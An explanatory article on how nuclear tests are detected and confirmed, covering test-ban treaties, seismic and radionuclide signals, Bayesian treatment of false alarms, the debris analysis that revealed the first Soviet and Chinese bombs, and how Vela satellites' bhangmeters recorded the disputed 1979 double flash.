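# Detecting first nuclear weapons tests and judging ambiguous events such as the 1979 Vela flash

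## What does a nuclear explosion give off, and what counts as confirmation?

Nuclear test detection means finding out from a distance that a state has exploded a nuclear device. Governments have done this since the late 1940s, when the United States began sampling the air for radioactive dust and so detected the first Soviet test in 1949. Satellites, seismometers and underwater microphones came later. Most known tests left plenty of evidence, but a few events remain in dispute. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, launched to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash like the one a nuclear explosion produces in the air. Specialists still disagree about what caused it.

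Three treaties limit nuclear testing. The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible (National Archives, *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976 (FAS, *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1974). The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions (NPT Briefing Book, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

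The 1996 treaty has still not taken effect, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted on the thirtieth anniversary of its signing. But the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is preparing to verify compliance and already runs most of the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of stations.

### Signals in air, water and rock

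A nuclear explosion releases energy from atomic nuclei by splitting heavy ones, such as those of uranium or plutonium (fission), or by joining light ones, such as those of hydrogen (fusion). All current weapons depend on a rapidly multiplying chain reaction of fissions, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*. A hydrogen bomb uses that reaction to set off fusion as well. Yield is the energy that the explosion releases, measured in tons or kilotons of TNT. A kiloton originally meant the energy of a thousand tons of TNT but now means a trillion calories, or 4.2 × 10¹² joules, as defined in the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

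A bomb that goes off in the open air creates a fireball that shines in two pulses. It also immediately releases gamma rays, a very energetic form of radiation, which drive electric currents in the surrounding air. Those currents emit a short burst of radio waves called the electromagnetic pulse. The blast also produces infrasound, sound between 0.01 and 10 hertz, which is too low for humans to hear and travels great distances. Finally, the explosion produces radionuclides, or radioactive isotopes. Some are fragments of split nuclei, and others form when neutrons from the explosion strike nearby metal, soil or water. Wind carries them away as particles and gases, in quantities far larger than modern instruments need to detect them. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that samplers could still detect debris from an atmospheric explosion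 after more than a week, even if it had mixed with all the air on earth.

Underwater explosions are detected mainly by sound. A layer of the deep ocean called the sound fixing and ranging (SOFAR) channel carries sound so efficiently that a hydrophone with a clear path to the source can register very small explosions. A deep explosion also leaves a bubble of gas, which expands and contracts as it rises and produces a repeating pattern in the signal. This pattern helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a large conventional one.

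Every known nuclear test since China's last atmospheric explosion in 1980 has taken place underground, where rock absorbs the light and the radio pulse. The main evidence of an underground test is the shaking of the ground. Radioactive gases may also provide evidence. Xenon is difficult to contain because it hardly reacts with anything, and it can escape through cracks immediately or seep out over weeks or months.

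Each of these signals can also come from sources other than bombs. Most of the entries below come from the National Research Council and from the CTBTO's *Monitoring technologies*.

| Signal | After burial | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Lost | Lightning |
| Radio pulse | Lost | Lightning |
| Seismic waves | Strong | Earthquakes, mine blasts, mine collapses |
| Radioactive particles | Mostly trapped, unless the explosion vents | Reactor accidents |
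| Radioactive gases | Often escape in part | Reactors, including those that make medical isotopes |
| Infrasound | Faint, from the moving ground | Volcanoes, meteors, storms, aircraft, rocket launches |
| Sound in water | Present if waves cross from rock into the sea | Earthquakes, undersea volcanoes, Antarctic ice |

### Seismic waves and magnitudes

Seismic waves travel either through the body of the earth or along its surface. The fastest body waves, which arrive first, are compressional waves, or P-waves. They push and pull the rock in the direction of travel. Shear waves, or S-waves, move the rock from side to side and travel about 60 percent as fast as P-waves. Surface waves resemble ripples on a pond, and at long range each ripple takes about 20 seconds to pass. An explosion pushes outward on the rock around it, which produces P-waves efficiently. A typical earthquake, in which rock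 slips along a fault, puts more of its energy into S-waves and surface waves.

For this reason it helps to measure the size of an event in two ways. To get body-wave magnitude (mb), seismologists correct each station's reading of the P-wave's amplitude for the distance and depth of the source, then average the results. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) comes from the slow waves that travel along the surface. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means ten times the amplitude and 0.3 of a unit means about twice. The National Academy of Sciences reports that when a shallow earthquake and an explosion have the same mb, the earthquake's surface waves are typically six to eight times larger. That is a difference of 0.8 to 0.9 in Ms.

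Converting either magnitude to a yield depends on the rock around the device, its depth and the path the waves take. For a small explosion of mb 3.8 in hard rock, the National Research Council's formulas give a yield of about 220 tons in regions where P-waves travel well and about 560 tons where they travel poorly.

### Five questions

Confirming a nuclear test requires answering five questions: whether an instrument recorded anything (detection), where and when the event happened (location), what kind of event it was, including whether it was nuclear (identification), how large it was (yield), and which state was responsible (attribution). Investigators may be able to answer one of these questions but not the next.

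Stations routinely detect signals whose source analysts cannot locate. A useful location usually requires signals at three or more stations. According to the National Academy of Sciences, analysts at the prototype data centre that preceded the CTBTO's present one could not assign 40 percent or more of a day's detections to any event, mostly because the source was too small for enough stations to record it.

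Monitors can locate an event without being able to tell what caused it. The CTBTO (2026) gave coordinates for two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, that its network recorded in western China on 22 June 2020. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said these data alone were not enough to assess the cause with confidence.

Evidence can also identify an explosion without establishing that it was nuclear. The seismic waves from North Korea's announced test of May 2009 clearly came from an explosion, but nobody reported any radionuclides, and the US Director of National Intelligence said only that it was "probably" nuclear. The same office had written "confirms" after a smaller North Korean explosion in October 2006, because air samples contained radioactive debris. The National Research Council presents the two statements together. The 2009 statement was less certain even though the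 seismic record was better.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the yields of each other's tests. Both knew that the explosions at each other's test sites were nuclear, and whose they were, but they disagreed about how to convert seismic magnitude into kilotons, and therefore about whether a given test exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Cooperation under the 1974 treaty eventually brought them to a common understanding.

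Nuclear tests are hardest to attribute when they take place away from land. If a state exploded a device from a ship or a plane, others might detect the explosion, locate it and estimate its yield without being able to tell who was responsible. A state could also test a device on another country's territory, and the physical evidence would then point to the host.

An official announcement can establish who claims a test before any instrument has confirmed an explosion. India stated that it had carried out two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but the regional stations that had recorded its larger test two days earlier detected nothing. According to the National Academy of Sciences, if the explosions happened, their seismic signals were at least 500 times smaller than those of 11 May.

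Under the CTBT, the CTBTO detects and locates events and can offer technical advice, while member states are responsible for identifying and attributing them. A report that the CTBTO has detected an event is therefore not a finding that a test took place.

### How much one alarm is worth

Monitoring produces false alarms and also misses some real tests. The CTBTO's data centre has at times had to shut down its automatic infrasound system because it generated too many false alarms. Its radionuclide analysts rank detections from 1 to 5, and each year a few detections from sources other than nuclear tests, such as reactors that make medical isotopes, reach the top rank. On 31 December 1992 a tiny seismic event occurred near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya, and specialists took several months to identify it as an earthquake. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists gained access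 to Central Asian archives and found 26 nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan that distant stations had not revealed at the time.

A more sensitive network detects smaller tests, but it also registers more small events that no one can explain. The National Academy of Sciences counts somewhat more than 7,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or above, along with perhaps a few hundred chemical explosions of magnitude 3 or above. Nuclear tests are very rare by comparison. Because of this difference in base rates (how common each kind of event is), even a good method will produce mostly false alarms when it screens tens of thousands of events and hardly any are tests.

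An example with invented numbers makes the point exact. Suppose that in any given year there is a 1 percent chance of a secret test in some stretch of ocean. A sensor watches the area. In a year with a test it gives an alarm 90 percent of the time, and in a year without one it gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Now take 10,000 such years. A test happens in 100 of them, and the sensor gives an alarm in 90. No test happens in the other 9,900, and the sensor gives an alarm in 495. So there are 585 years with an alarm, and in only 90 of them was there a test:

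P(test | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The alarm has raised the probability of a test from 1 percent to about 15 percent, a large increase that still leaves a test unlikely. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, or prior probability. Someone who had put the chance of a test at 10 percent would reach 67 percent after the same alarm. Two competent people can therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about the event, because they began with different views of how likely such a test was.

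We can now add a second sensor that works on a different principle and has the same error rates. A false alarm in one sensor must not make a false alarm in the other more likely. The second sensor responds in 81 of the 90 years with a test and a first alarm, and in about 25 of the 495 years with only a false alarm. When both sensors respond, the probability of a test is therefore 81 out of 106, or roughly 77 percent. Modern American satellites come close to this arrangement. Their electromagnetic pulse detectors can operate independently of the optical ones, and the National Research Council judges that these detectors can provide credible confirmation of an atmospheric explosion.

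If the second sensor detects nothing, that is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often the sensor detects real tests. With the numbers above, a non-detection would lower the probability from 15 percent to about 2 percent. If the sensor responded to only 30 percent of real tests, the probability would fall only to about 12 percent. Failure to find radioactive gas after an underground explosion is often closer to this weaker evidence, since the gas may have stayed below ground or the wind may have carried it past the stations.

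A second alarm is weaker evidence when the two sensors share a fault. If both draw on the same faulty power supply, for example, the second might repeat 80 percent of the first's false alarms. It would then respond in 81 of the years with a test, as before, but also in 396 of the years without one. The probability of a test after both alarms would be 81 out of 477, or 17 percent, so the second alarm would add only two percentage points despite looking like corroboration.

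Instruments that work perfectly can also share a limitation. A single chemical charge, buried deep enough to contain the rock it breaks, produces the same seismic waves as a small nuclear explosion. Ten more seismometers would improve the location estimate and might remove any doubt that the event was an explosion, but they would not help show whether it was nuclear. The CTBTO says that, of the four technologies in its network, only radionuclide monitoring can settle that question.

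## How did debris in the air reveal the first Soviet and Chinese bombs?

In the spring of 1947 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it had no way of detecting another state's test. Lewis Strauss had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme. He asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a Soviet test and learned that they were doing nothing. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford of the Naval Research Laboratory, describes how his question led the laboratory's scientists to look for fallout. Strauss thought that continuous sampling of the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover a foreign test, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. In September General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the air force responsibility for detecting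 atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The office that did this work soon took the name AFOAT-1.

### Choosing a method

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, doubted that air sampling would work because he expected a high-altitude explosion to leave particles too few and too small to catch. But in March 1948 Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small Boston instrument company called Tracerlab, calculated that as the fireball cooled, the vaporised bomb would condense into particles large enough for a filter to trap.

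The Air Force tested the idea a few weeks later at Operation Sandstone, a series of three American explosions at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific. It also tried almost every other detection method. Two Army teams even watched for the flash reflected off the moon (Gordin 2009, *To Catch a Bug*).

Most of the methods did badly, according to the US Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948). Seismographs picked up the explosions only within 500 miles, and nobody could reliably tell their signals from those of small earthquakes. Acoustic sensors had a range of 1,000 to 1,700 miles, still too short to detect a test deep inside the Soviet Union. Radiation counters on the ground failed beyond about 600 miles because too little debris fell that far away.

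However, paper filters on B-29 aircraft collected fission products from all three explosions at great distances. Passing a large volume of air through a filter concentrates the debris, and the Air Force estimated that this made the method about a thousand times more sensitive than measuring the cloud's radiation directly. A filter also gives chemists a sample from which they can identify the radioactive isotopes, whereas a counter shows only that radioactivity has risen above its usual level.

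The argument about money continued after Sandstone. AFOAT-1 asked for $30 million for research and development in the 1949 financial year. Northrup and Rock, two of its scientists, wrote in a classified CIA journal in 1966 that a Defense Department committee under Oppenheimer approved only the work on debris and some studies of how to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The committee refused further work on sound, which it considered ambiguous and unpromising at long range. Successive cuts reduced the $30 million to $6 million.

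The Navy used a cheaper method, collecting rain, which washes fallout out of the air. Friedman and his colleagues gathered it from aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and at Kodiak, Alaska, then added aluminium sulphate, which forms clumps that carry fine particles to the bottom of the tank. They had already tested the method on old rainwater from cisterns in the Virgin Islands, reducing 2,500 gallons to five gallons of sludge, and had found three fission products in the proportions expected from Sandstone. In July 1948 a chemist from the laboratory also sampled ponds in the Aleutian Islands and on Kodiak and found no fission products, so any found there later would be new.

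### Alert 112

By April 1949 B-29 weather planes were flying regular routes from Alaska to Japan and to the North Pole, with filters mounted outside the fuselage. After each landing, technicians put the filters under a Geiger counter. AFOAT-1 first set the alert level at 100 counts per minute, then lowered it to 50 on 1 August. The system produced 111 alerts before the first real one, which is unsurprising given how rare tests were. Most accounts attribute all 111 to natural causes such as volcanic dust. But Northrup and Rock mention that certain planes kept coming back radioactive because they were still contaminated from flying close to the Eniwetok explosions.

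The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and kept the test secret. On 3 September, a B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska passed through the debris east of the Kamchatka Peninsula. The CIA director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, reported on 9 September that the first sample had been "secured 3 September" (*Report of Surveilance*, 1949). *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, a reprint of a text by William Burr of the National Security Archive, dates the flight to 1 September, but the Archive's own version gives 3 September (Burr, 2009).

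One filter, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts per minute, too few to trigger an alert under the threshold used before August. A second filter from the same plane gave 153, which would have triggered an alert even under the old threshold.

The news reached AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington that Saturday evening. A chart from Friday's intelligence briefing listed 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely. The filter took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in California. Meanwhile, technicians in Alaska kept measuring how fast its radioactivity declined. Most natural radioactivity on a filter decays within hours, and at Sandstone a measurement begun four hours after collection had usually distinguished it from fission products. As the readings came in over the weekend, the staff in Washington became increasingly sure that the filter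 held fresh fission debris.

They did not know whether the plane had flown into the front or the back of a cloud, so they sent out more planes. On Monday a plane from Guam recorded 1,000 counts per minute. By 16 September, crews who had not been told what they were looking for had made 92 special flights and brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute.

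Tracerlab telephoned at 3:30 a.m. on 7 September to report barium and cerium, and again before 9 a.m. to report molybdenum. All three are common fission products. AFOAT-1 sent a filter to Los Alamos for separate analysis, and chemists there also found fission products, probably no more than a month old. On 10 September American officials warned the British that the cloud was about to pass north of Scotland. Burr notes that the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed it. The British then made special flights, which collected up to 20 times as much radioactivity as their filters had ever collected from a Sandstone explosion.

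At Kodiak the Navy's detector gave strong signals in the rain between 6 and 17 September, and fission products from the rainwater produced tens of thousands of counts per minute. The Navy's samples were valuable because they had never been near an Air Force plane. Neither a contaminated B-29 nor a mistake at Tracerlab could have put fission products into rain in Alaska. The Navy's system had also shown that it could return a negative result, finding no debris when AFOAT-1 raised a false alarm in mid-August.

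### Dating an explosion from two isotopes

Chemists can work out the age of bomb debris by measuring two isotopes that decay at different rates. Fission produces the two in a known proportion, and because each decays at a fixed rate, that proportion changes predictably with time. Measuring only one isotope is not enough, because its unknown starting amount depends on the size of the bomb and on how much of the cloud the filter caught.

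An isotope's decay constant, λ, is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its half-life. Its fission yield, Y, is the number of its atoms produced per hundred fissions. Activity is the number of decays per second, which equals λ times the number of atoms present. For a fast-decaying isotope 1 and a slow-decaying isotope 2, the ratio of activities at the moment of the explosion is

R₀ = (Y₁ × λ₁) / (Y₂ × λ₂)

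and after a time t it has fallen to

R = R₀ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₂)t)

which gives the age of the debris:

t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.75 days and zirconium-95 one of 64 days, so their decay constants are 0.0544 and 0.0108 per day. In a plutonium bomb, about 5.3 of every hundred fissions lead to barium-140 and 4.8 to zirconium-95. R₀ is therefore about 5.5. Suppose that a laboratory measures a sample on 10 September and finds that the barium is 3.3 times as active as the zirconium (an invented figure). Then

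t = ln(5.5 / 3.3) / 0.0436 ≈ 12 days

and the explosion took place on about 29 August.

An error of 10 percent in the measured ratio R moves the calculated date by about two days. Pairing zirconium with molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours, reduces this shift to less than ten hours for the same 10 percent error. But only about 5 percent of the molybdenum remains after twelve days, so the laboratory has to work fast.

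The chemist must also know what the bomb was made of, because the proportions of barium and zirconium produced depend slightly on the fuel. Using the uranium-235 figures for the sample above would give an age of eight or nine days instead of twelve. The two elements can also end up on different particles, because barium-140 begins in the fireball as a gas, xenon-140, while zirconium condenses early. A filter may then catch too much of one relative to the other.

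These difficulties help explain why the dates estimated in 1949 varied. The Navy put the explosion no earlier than 24 August. AFOAT-1 gave a range of 27 to 30 August, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Secretary of Defense that it had happened between 26 and 29 August. According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab's estimate was off by only an hour. That accuracy would require knowing the molybdenum ratio, including the starting proportions, to about 1 percent, so if Tracerlab did get that close, luck probably helped. Gordin writes that American analysts settled on 27 August as the most probable date and believed it until the mid-1950s.

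Meteorologists traced the cloud backwards along the winds to find where the bomb had exploded. They had no wind measurements from inside the Soviet Union for the first few days, so they calculated the wind from differences in air pressure and the earth's rotation. This method could be wrong by 25 percent either way. The possible locations on their maps ranged from 35 to 170 degrees east, nearly the whole width of the country.

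Acoustic records eventually showed where and when the test took place much better than debris had. When AFOAT-1 rechecked them, it found weak signals at two stations that everyone had missed in September. According to Burr, American intelligence apparently fixed the site to within 100 miles and the time to within ten minutes. Northrup and Rock write that the signals also gave a yield estimate of about 20 kilotons. Oppenheimer's committee had refused to develop acoustic detection, though it was right that debris was the better way to discover a test.

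### A volcano, Hanford or an accident?

Hillenkoetter's report of 9 September listed four possible causes of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, or waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant.

Hillenkoetter took the volcanic explanation seriously because a volcano had erupted in the north Japanese islands on 2 September. But the results Tracerlab had telephoned in two days before his report already made that explanation very unlikely. Volcanoes release natural uranium and thorium and the elements they decay into, but not large amounts of molybdenum-99, almost all of which decays within a few weeks of forming. Either the results had not yet reached Hillenkoetter or he did not trust them.

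For the debris to have come from Hanford, radioactive gases would have had to drift west over the Pacific, rise, and return on the prevailing westerly winds. But zirconium and molybdenum do not leak from a plant as gases, and the wind analysis indicated that the debris came from Asia.

An accident at a Soviet plant was harder to exclude, since reactors also produce fission products, but the dating method helped. A bomb's fission products all form within about a millionth of a second, so every pair of isotopes should give the same age. A reactor produces them continuously, and the short-lived ones soon decay as fast as they form while the long-lived ones keep accumulating, so different pairs give different ages. For fuel just removed from a reactor after running steadily for 100 days, the formula above would date the "explosion" to 28 days earlier using barium and zirconium, but only 11 days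 earlier using molybdenum and zirconium. Tracerlab routinely compared the ages and accepted a sample as bomb debris only if they agreed.

Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, chaired a panel that included Oppenheimer and reviewed all the evidence. According to Northrup and Rock, the panel judged none of the alternative explanations technically likely. It could not rule out every one of them, but those that remained would have required enough plutonium to make a bomb. So even if the panel had been wrong about the explosion, the Soviet Union would still have had the material for a weapon years earlier than expected.

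The best evidence against an accident came later, from plutonium in the Kodiak rainwater. Chemists at the Naval Research Laboratory separated a trace of it, enough to give about ten counts per minute. Los Alamos purified the sample, and a chemist at the University of California then found that its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor.

### The announcement and the estimate

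While the samples were still coming in, the detection programme nearly lost its funding. A study panel set up that spring recommended cutting the programme's budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed, and by 16 September the Defense Department had ordered a stop to further spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the responsible official to withdraw the order.

On 20 September, the date of the Bush panel's report, the CIA's Office of Research and Estimates produced a paper repeating the standing forecast that the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Burr attributes this to analysts who had lost touch with scientific intelligence. They had also neglected reports from the CIA's own agents about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made distilled calcium, a material used in producing uranium metal. The forecast gave mid-1950 as a remote possibility, and Hillenkoetter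 later told Congress that the error was only a few months, but Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The forecast also affected how people read the evidence. Anyone who thought a Soviet bomb was four years away had good reason to suspect a volcano first, particularly after 111 false alarms. But the chemical analysis changed minds quickly. John Manley, a senior Atomic Energy Commission scientist, recalled that by 14 September 95 percent of the experts working on the data were convinced it was a bomb.

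President Truman received confirmation of the Soviet test on 21 September, according to *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019). Two days later officials met to discuss what to announce, in the office of Stephen Early, a former White House press secretary then at the Defense Department. Some wanted to wait a few days for fuller chemical results, but Early took a telephone call and told the meeting that a rumour of the test would be circulating within an hour. The White House released Truman's statement at once. It referred to an "atomic explosion", not a bomb, and gave neither a date nor any hint of how the United States knew (Truman, 1949). The Soviet leaders had not known that Washington could detect a test, but they later learned the method from spies at the British embassy.

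### What the debris showed about design

Debris also contains evidence of what a bomb was made of. Uranium and plutonium split into somewhat different mixtures of fragments. For example, plutonium fission produces roughly ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 fission. Neutrons also leave traces in the material around the core. When uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it turns into neptunium-239 within about half an hour. Tracerlab found neptunium in the 1949 samples but had no standard to measure it against, so Los Alamos made one by irradiating material over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it that Monday. AFOAT-1 concluded that the Soviet device had a plutonium core inside a tamper of ordinary uranium, a heavy shell that holds the core together for an instant longer.

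The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had the same arrangement. Invention & Technology treats the resemblance as proof of large-scale espionage. The Soviets had copied the design, but the debris alone could not have proved this, because a competent team working independently might well have chosen the same materials. According to Burr, American analysts in September 1949 still did not know how deeply Soviet intelligence had penetrated the wartime bomb project.

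It was harder to determine whether the Soviet test of August 1953 involved a hydrogen bomb. Four days before the test, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, had declared that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The debris partly supported his claim. Fusion releases neutrons several times more energetic than most of those from fission, and these can knock a neutron out of uranium-238 to make uranium-237. Within days the Atomic Energy Commission announced that the test had involved both fission and fusion.

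But a bomb can use fusion in very different ways. In the American "Mike" test of 1952, radiation from a first-stage fission bomb compressed a separate second stage that contained the fusion fuel. Designers can make such a weapon almost as powerful as they like. A simpler design puts layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a single fission core and squeezes everything with conventional explosives. The fusion neutrons cause more fission in the uranium, which raises the yield, but only up to a limit.

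The physicists Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi studied the 1953 debris with a group at Los Alamos. Bethe later told the historian Richard Rhodes that they had identified alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride, compressed by high explosives in a single stage. The bomb yielded 400 kilotons, compared with 10.4 megatons for Mike.

It is less certain how the Los Alamos group reached this conclusion, because the published explanations come from outside specialists. Howard Morland suggests that weaker compression would have left fewer products of nuclear reactions in the debris. Carey Sublette points to very heavy elements. In the Mike explosion, neutrons were so dense that uranium atoms absorbed many in quick succession and became einsteinium and fermium, which nobody had seen before. The absence of these elements from the 1953 Soviet debris would indicate that the Soviets had not yet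 learned to compress fusion fuel with radiation. Both explanations are physically reasonable and compatible. Neither specialist mentions that the group also knew what they might be looking at, because the American physicist Edward Teller had already devised a layered bomb of this kind, called the Alarm Clock. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage bomb in November 1955.

China announced its first test on the day it took place, 16 October 1964, so nobody needed debris to learn of it. American officials had seen preparations at the Lop Nur test site in satellite photographs, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said publicly in September that a test might be near. But they did not know what fuel the bomb would use. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used plutonium in their first tests, and American analysts expected China to do the same. They judged in an intelligence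 estimate of 26 August that the site could be ready in about two months, but that China would probably not test before the end of the year because it did not seem to have enough fissile material. The only plutonium reactor they thought they had identified, at Baotou, appeared to have started too recently to have produced enough.

Within days of the explosion, American laboratories found that the debris came from a uranium-235 bomb. This isotope makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, so a state that uses it in a weapon needs highly enriched uranium. Analysts knew about an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but their forecast failed because they did not believe the plant could yet supply a bomb and were watching a different material. The plant had begun producing weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

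Debris can also help show how efficiently a bomb used its uranium. The Chinese test, usually estimated at 22 kilotons, required the fission of about 1.2 kilograms. The Hiroshima bomb, which fired one piece of uranium into another, contained about 64 kilograms and split less than one, so its debris held a lot of unused uranium for each fission fragment. An implosion bomb, which squeezes a smaller core from all sides, leaves much less. China's first test used an implosion bomb, the harder of the two designs to build.

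## How does a satellite recognise a nuclear explosion by its light?

A satellite's optical sensor can tell a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from lightning or sunlight glinting off dust because the nuclear fireball brightens twice, and the timing of the two pulses depends mainly on the yield. The light reaches the satellite in less than half a second, whereas the wind took five days to carry debris from the first Soviet test to an American plane. Satellites can also watch oceans that no sampling flight crosses.

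### Why the fireball brightens twice

*Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979) explains the flash using a 19-kiloton test in Nevada on 1 May 1952. Within a microsecond, the explosion heats the bomb's material to about 10 million degrees. The air within a few metres absorbs the X-rays this material gives off and reaches about a million degrees. The hot air and bomb vapour form the fireball. As it expands, a shock front, which is a thin shell of highly compressed air, develops at its surface.

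The shell glows intensely, but at first it is opaque, so an observer sees only its outer surface. The total light depends on the surface's brightness and area. For a fraction of a millisecond, the area grows faster than the brightness falls, and the light rises to a first peak. The shell keeps sweeping up cold air and soon cools so much that the light fades, even though the gas inside it is still far hotter. As the shell cools further, it becomes transparent and light from the interior escapes. The flash then rises to a second peak before the interior cools too.

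In the 1952 test, the light first peaked after 0.3 milliseconds, when the fireball was about 50 metres across. It dimmed to a minimum at 12 milliseconds, when the fireball was 200 metres across, and peaked again at about 130 milliseconds, when the fireball was roughly 355 metres across. The two peaks were similar in brightness, but the second pulse lasted about 100 times as long and carried about 99 percent of the light energy. Graphs of the flash usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes the two pulses look similar in width.

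The flash looks much the same whether the energy came from fission or fusion, so it provides little of the information about the bomb's design that chemists get from debris. But extra material around the bomb can change the first pulse. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) describes computer models in which several tons of material delay the first peak without moving the minimum or the second peak. In a model of a one-kiloton explosion surrounded by 100 tons of seawater, the first pulse disappears.

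The double flash also depends on altitude. Above about 30 kilometres, the air is so thin that the shock front no longer becomes opaque soon enough to hide the interior. As altitude increases, the dip between the pulses fades and then vanishes, according to *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the standard American handbook. A double flash is good evidence of a nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere, but its absence does not rule out one higher up.

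### What else could produce such a flash?

Some natural flashes are as sudden as the first pulse, and others last as long as the second. Barasch compared lightning with a one-kiloton explosion, whose main pulse emits about 10¹² joules in half a second and peaks at about 4 × 10¹² watts. Rare lightning strokes called superbolts emit about 10⁹ joules of visible light in a single short flash.

To make lightning look as much like a bomb as possible, Barasch imagined an ordinary stroke followed by a 100-millisecond superbolt, longer than any that had been observed. Its peak power would still be about 400 times too low. A large meteor can shine for long enough and may release as much energy as a small bomb, but it usually brightens gradually as it falls into denser air. It would not normally produce a peak within a millisecond, followed by a dip and a much longer pulse.

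Barasch's conclusion that the nuclear flash is "unmistakable" is sound for light sources on or near the earth. But a satellite measures only the light that reaches it, and a faint object close to the sensor can deliver as much light as a powerful one far away. Wright and De Geer describe a 1980 calculation in which a sunlit object about a millimetre across, starting about two metres from the satellite, reproduced the brightness recorded in 1979. The object had to have a very particular shape and motion, and those who made the calculation thought such an object extremely unlikely. Even so, the calculation shows why a satellite needs a way to tell whether a light is near or far.

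### The Vela satellites and their two sensors

The United States launched the Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for violations of the 1963 treaty. The first ones looked for explosions in space. According to Wright and De Geer, the first pair with optical sensors facing the earth was launched in April 1967.

Vela 6911, the satellite that recorded the 1979 flash, orbited at about 110,000 kilometres, more than a quarter of the way to the moon, with the whole disc of the earth in view. It was about 1.2 metres across and had 26 sides, 24 of them covered with solar panels. One of the other two always faced the earth, and the satellite turned once every 64 seconds around the axis pointing at the earth. It also carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, according to the National Security Archive.

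The satellite had two bhangmeters on the side facing the earth. These sensors record how the brightness of a flash changes over milliseconds. Each used a silicon photodiode, which turns light into an electric current. A bhangmeter began recording only when the light was bright enough and rising fast enough, so slow changes in sunlight reflected from clouds did not set it off. The two had separate trigger circuits and different sensitivities, so a weak explosion could trigger one and not the other, as apparently happened with a small Chinese test in December 1978.

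The recorder had to capture a first peak lasting a fraction of a millisecond and a second peak lasting hundreds of milliseconds. To save memory, the Velas took readings close together at first and then further and further apart. With 20 readings for each tenfold increase in time, for example, 80 would cover 0.1 milliseconds to one second, whereas readings every 0.1 milliseconds would require 10,000. On Vela 6911, about half the readings fell within the first 30 milliseconds.

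A bhangmeter recorded a flash's brightness but not its position. A separate optical sensor was supposed to locate the source, but it needed a stronger first peak than the bhangmeters did. The 1979 flash was too weak to trigger it, so the source could have been anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres across.

The pair of bhangmeters provided a check on whether a light was distant. When both sensors receive the same distant light, a given reading on one should always go with the same reading on the other, even though one is more sensitive. The panel of scientists that reviewed the 1979 signal for the White House, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an example that Wright and De Geer quote. If the sensors read 20 and 10 at one moment, and the first later reads 20 again, the second should read 10 again. The ratio between the two readings can change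 with brightness, but a plot of one sensor's readings against the other's should form a single narrow curve.

An object near the satellite can break this relation between the two bhangmeters' readings, because the sensors sat about 30 centimetres apart and light from the object reached them at different angles. An object two metres straight in front of one sensor is about 8.5 degrees off the centre of the other's view. The two sensors responded almost identically to light within 6 degrees of the centre, but beyond that their sensitivity fell at different rates. One had lost nine-tenths of its sensitivity at about 10 degrees, the other at about 15. The relation between the readings would therefore change as a nearby object moved. For a light source 110,000 kilometres away, the 30-centimetre gap makes no measurable difference to the angle.

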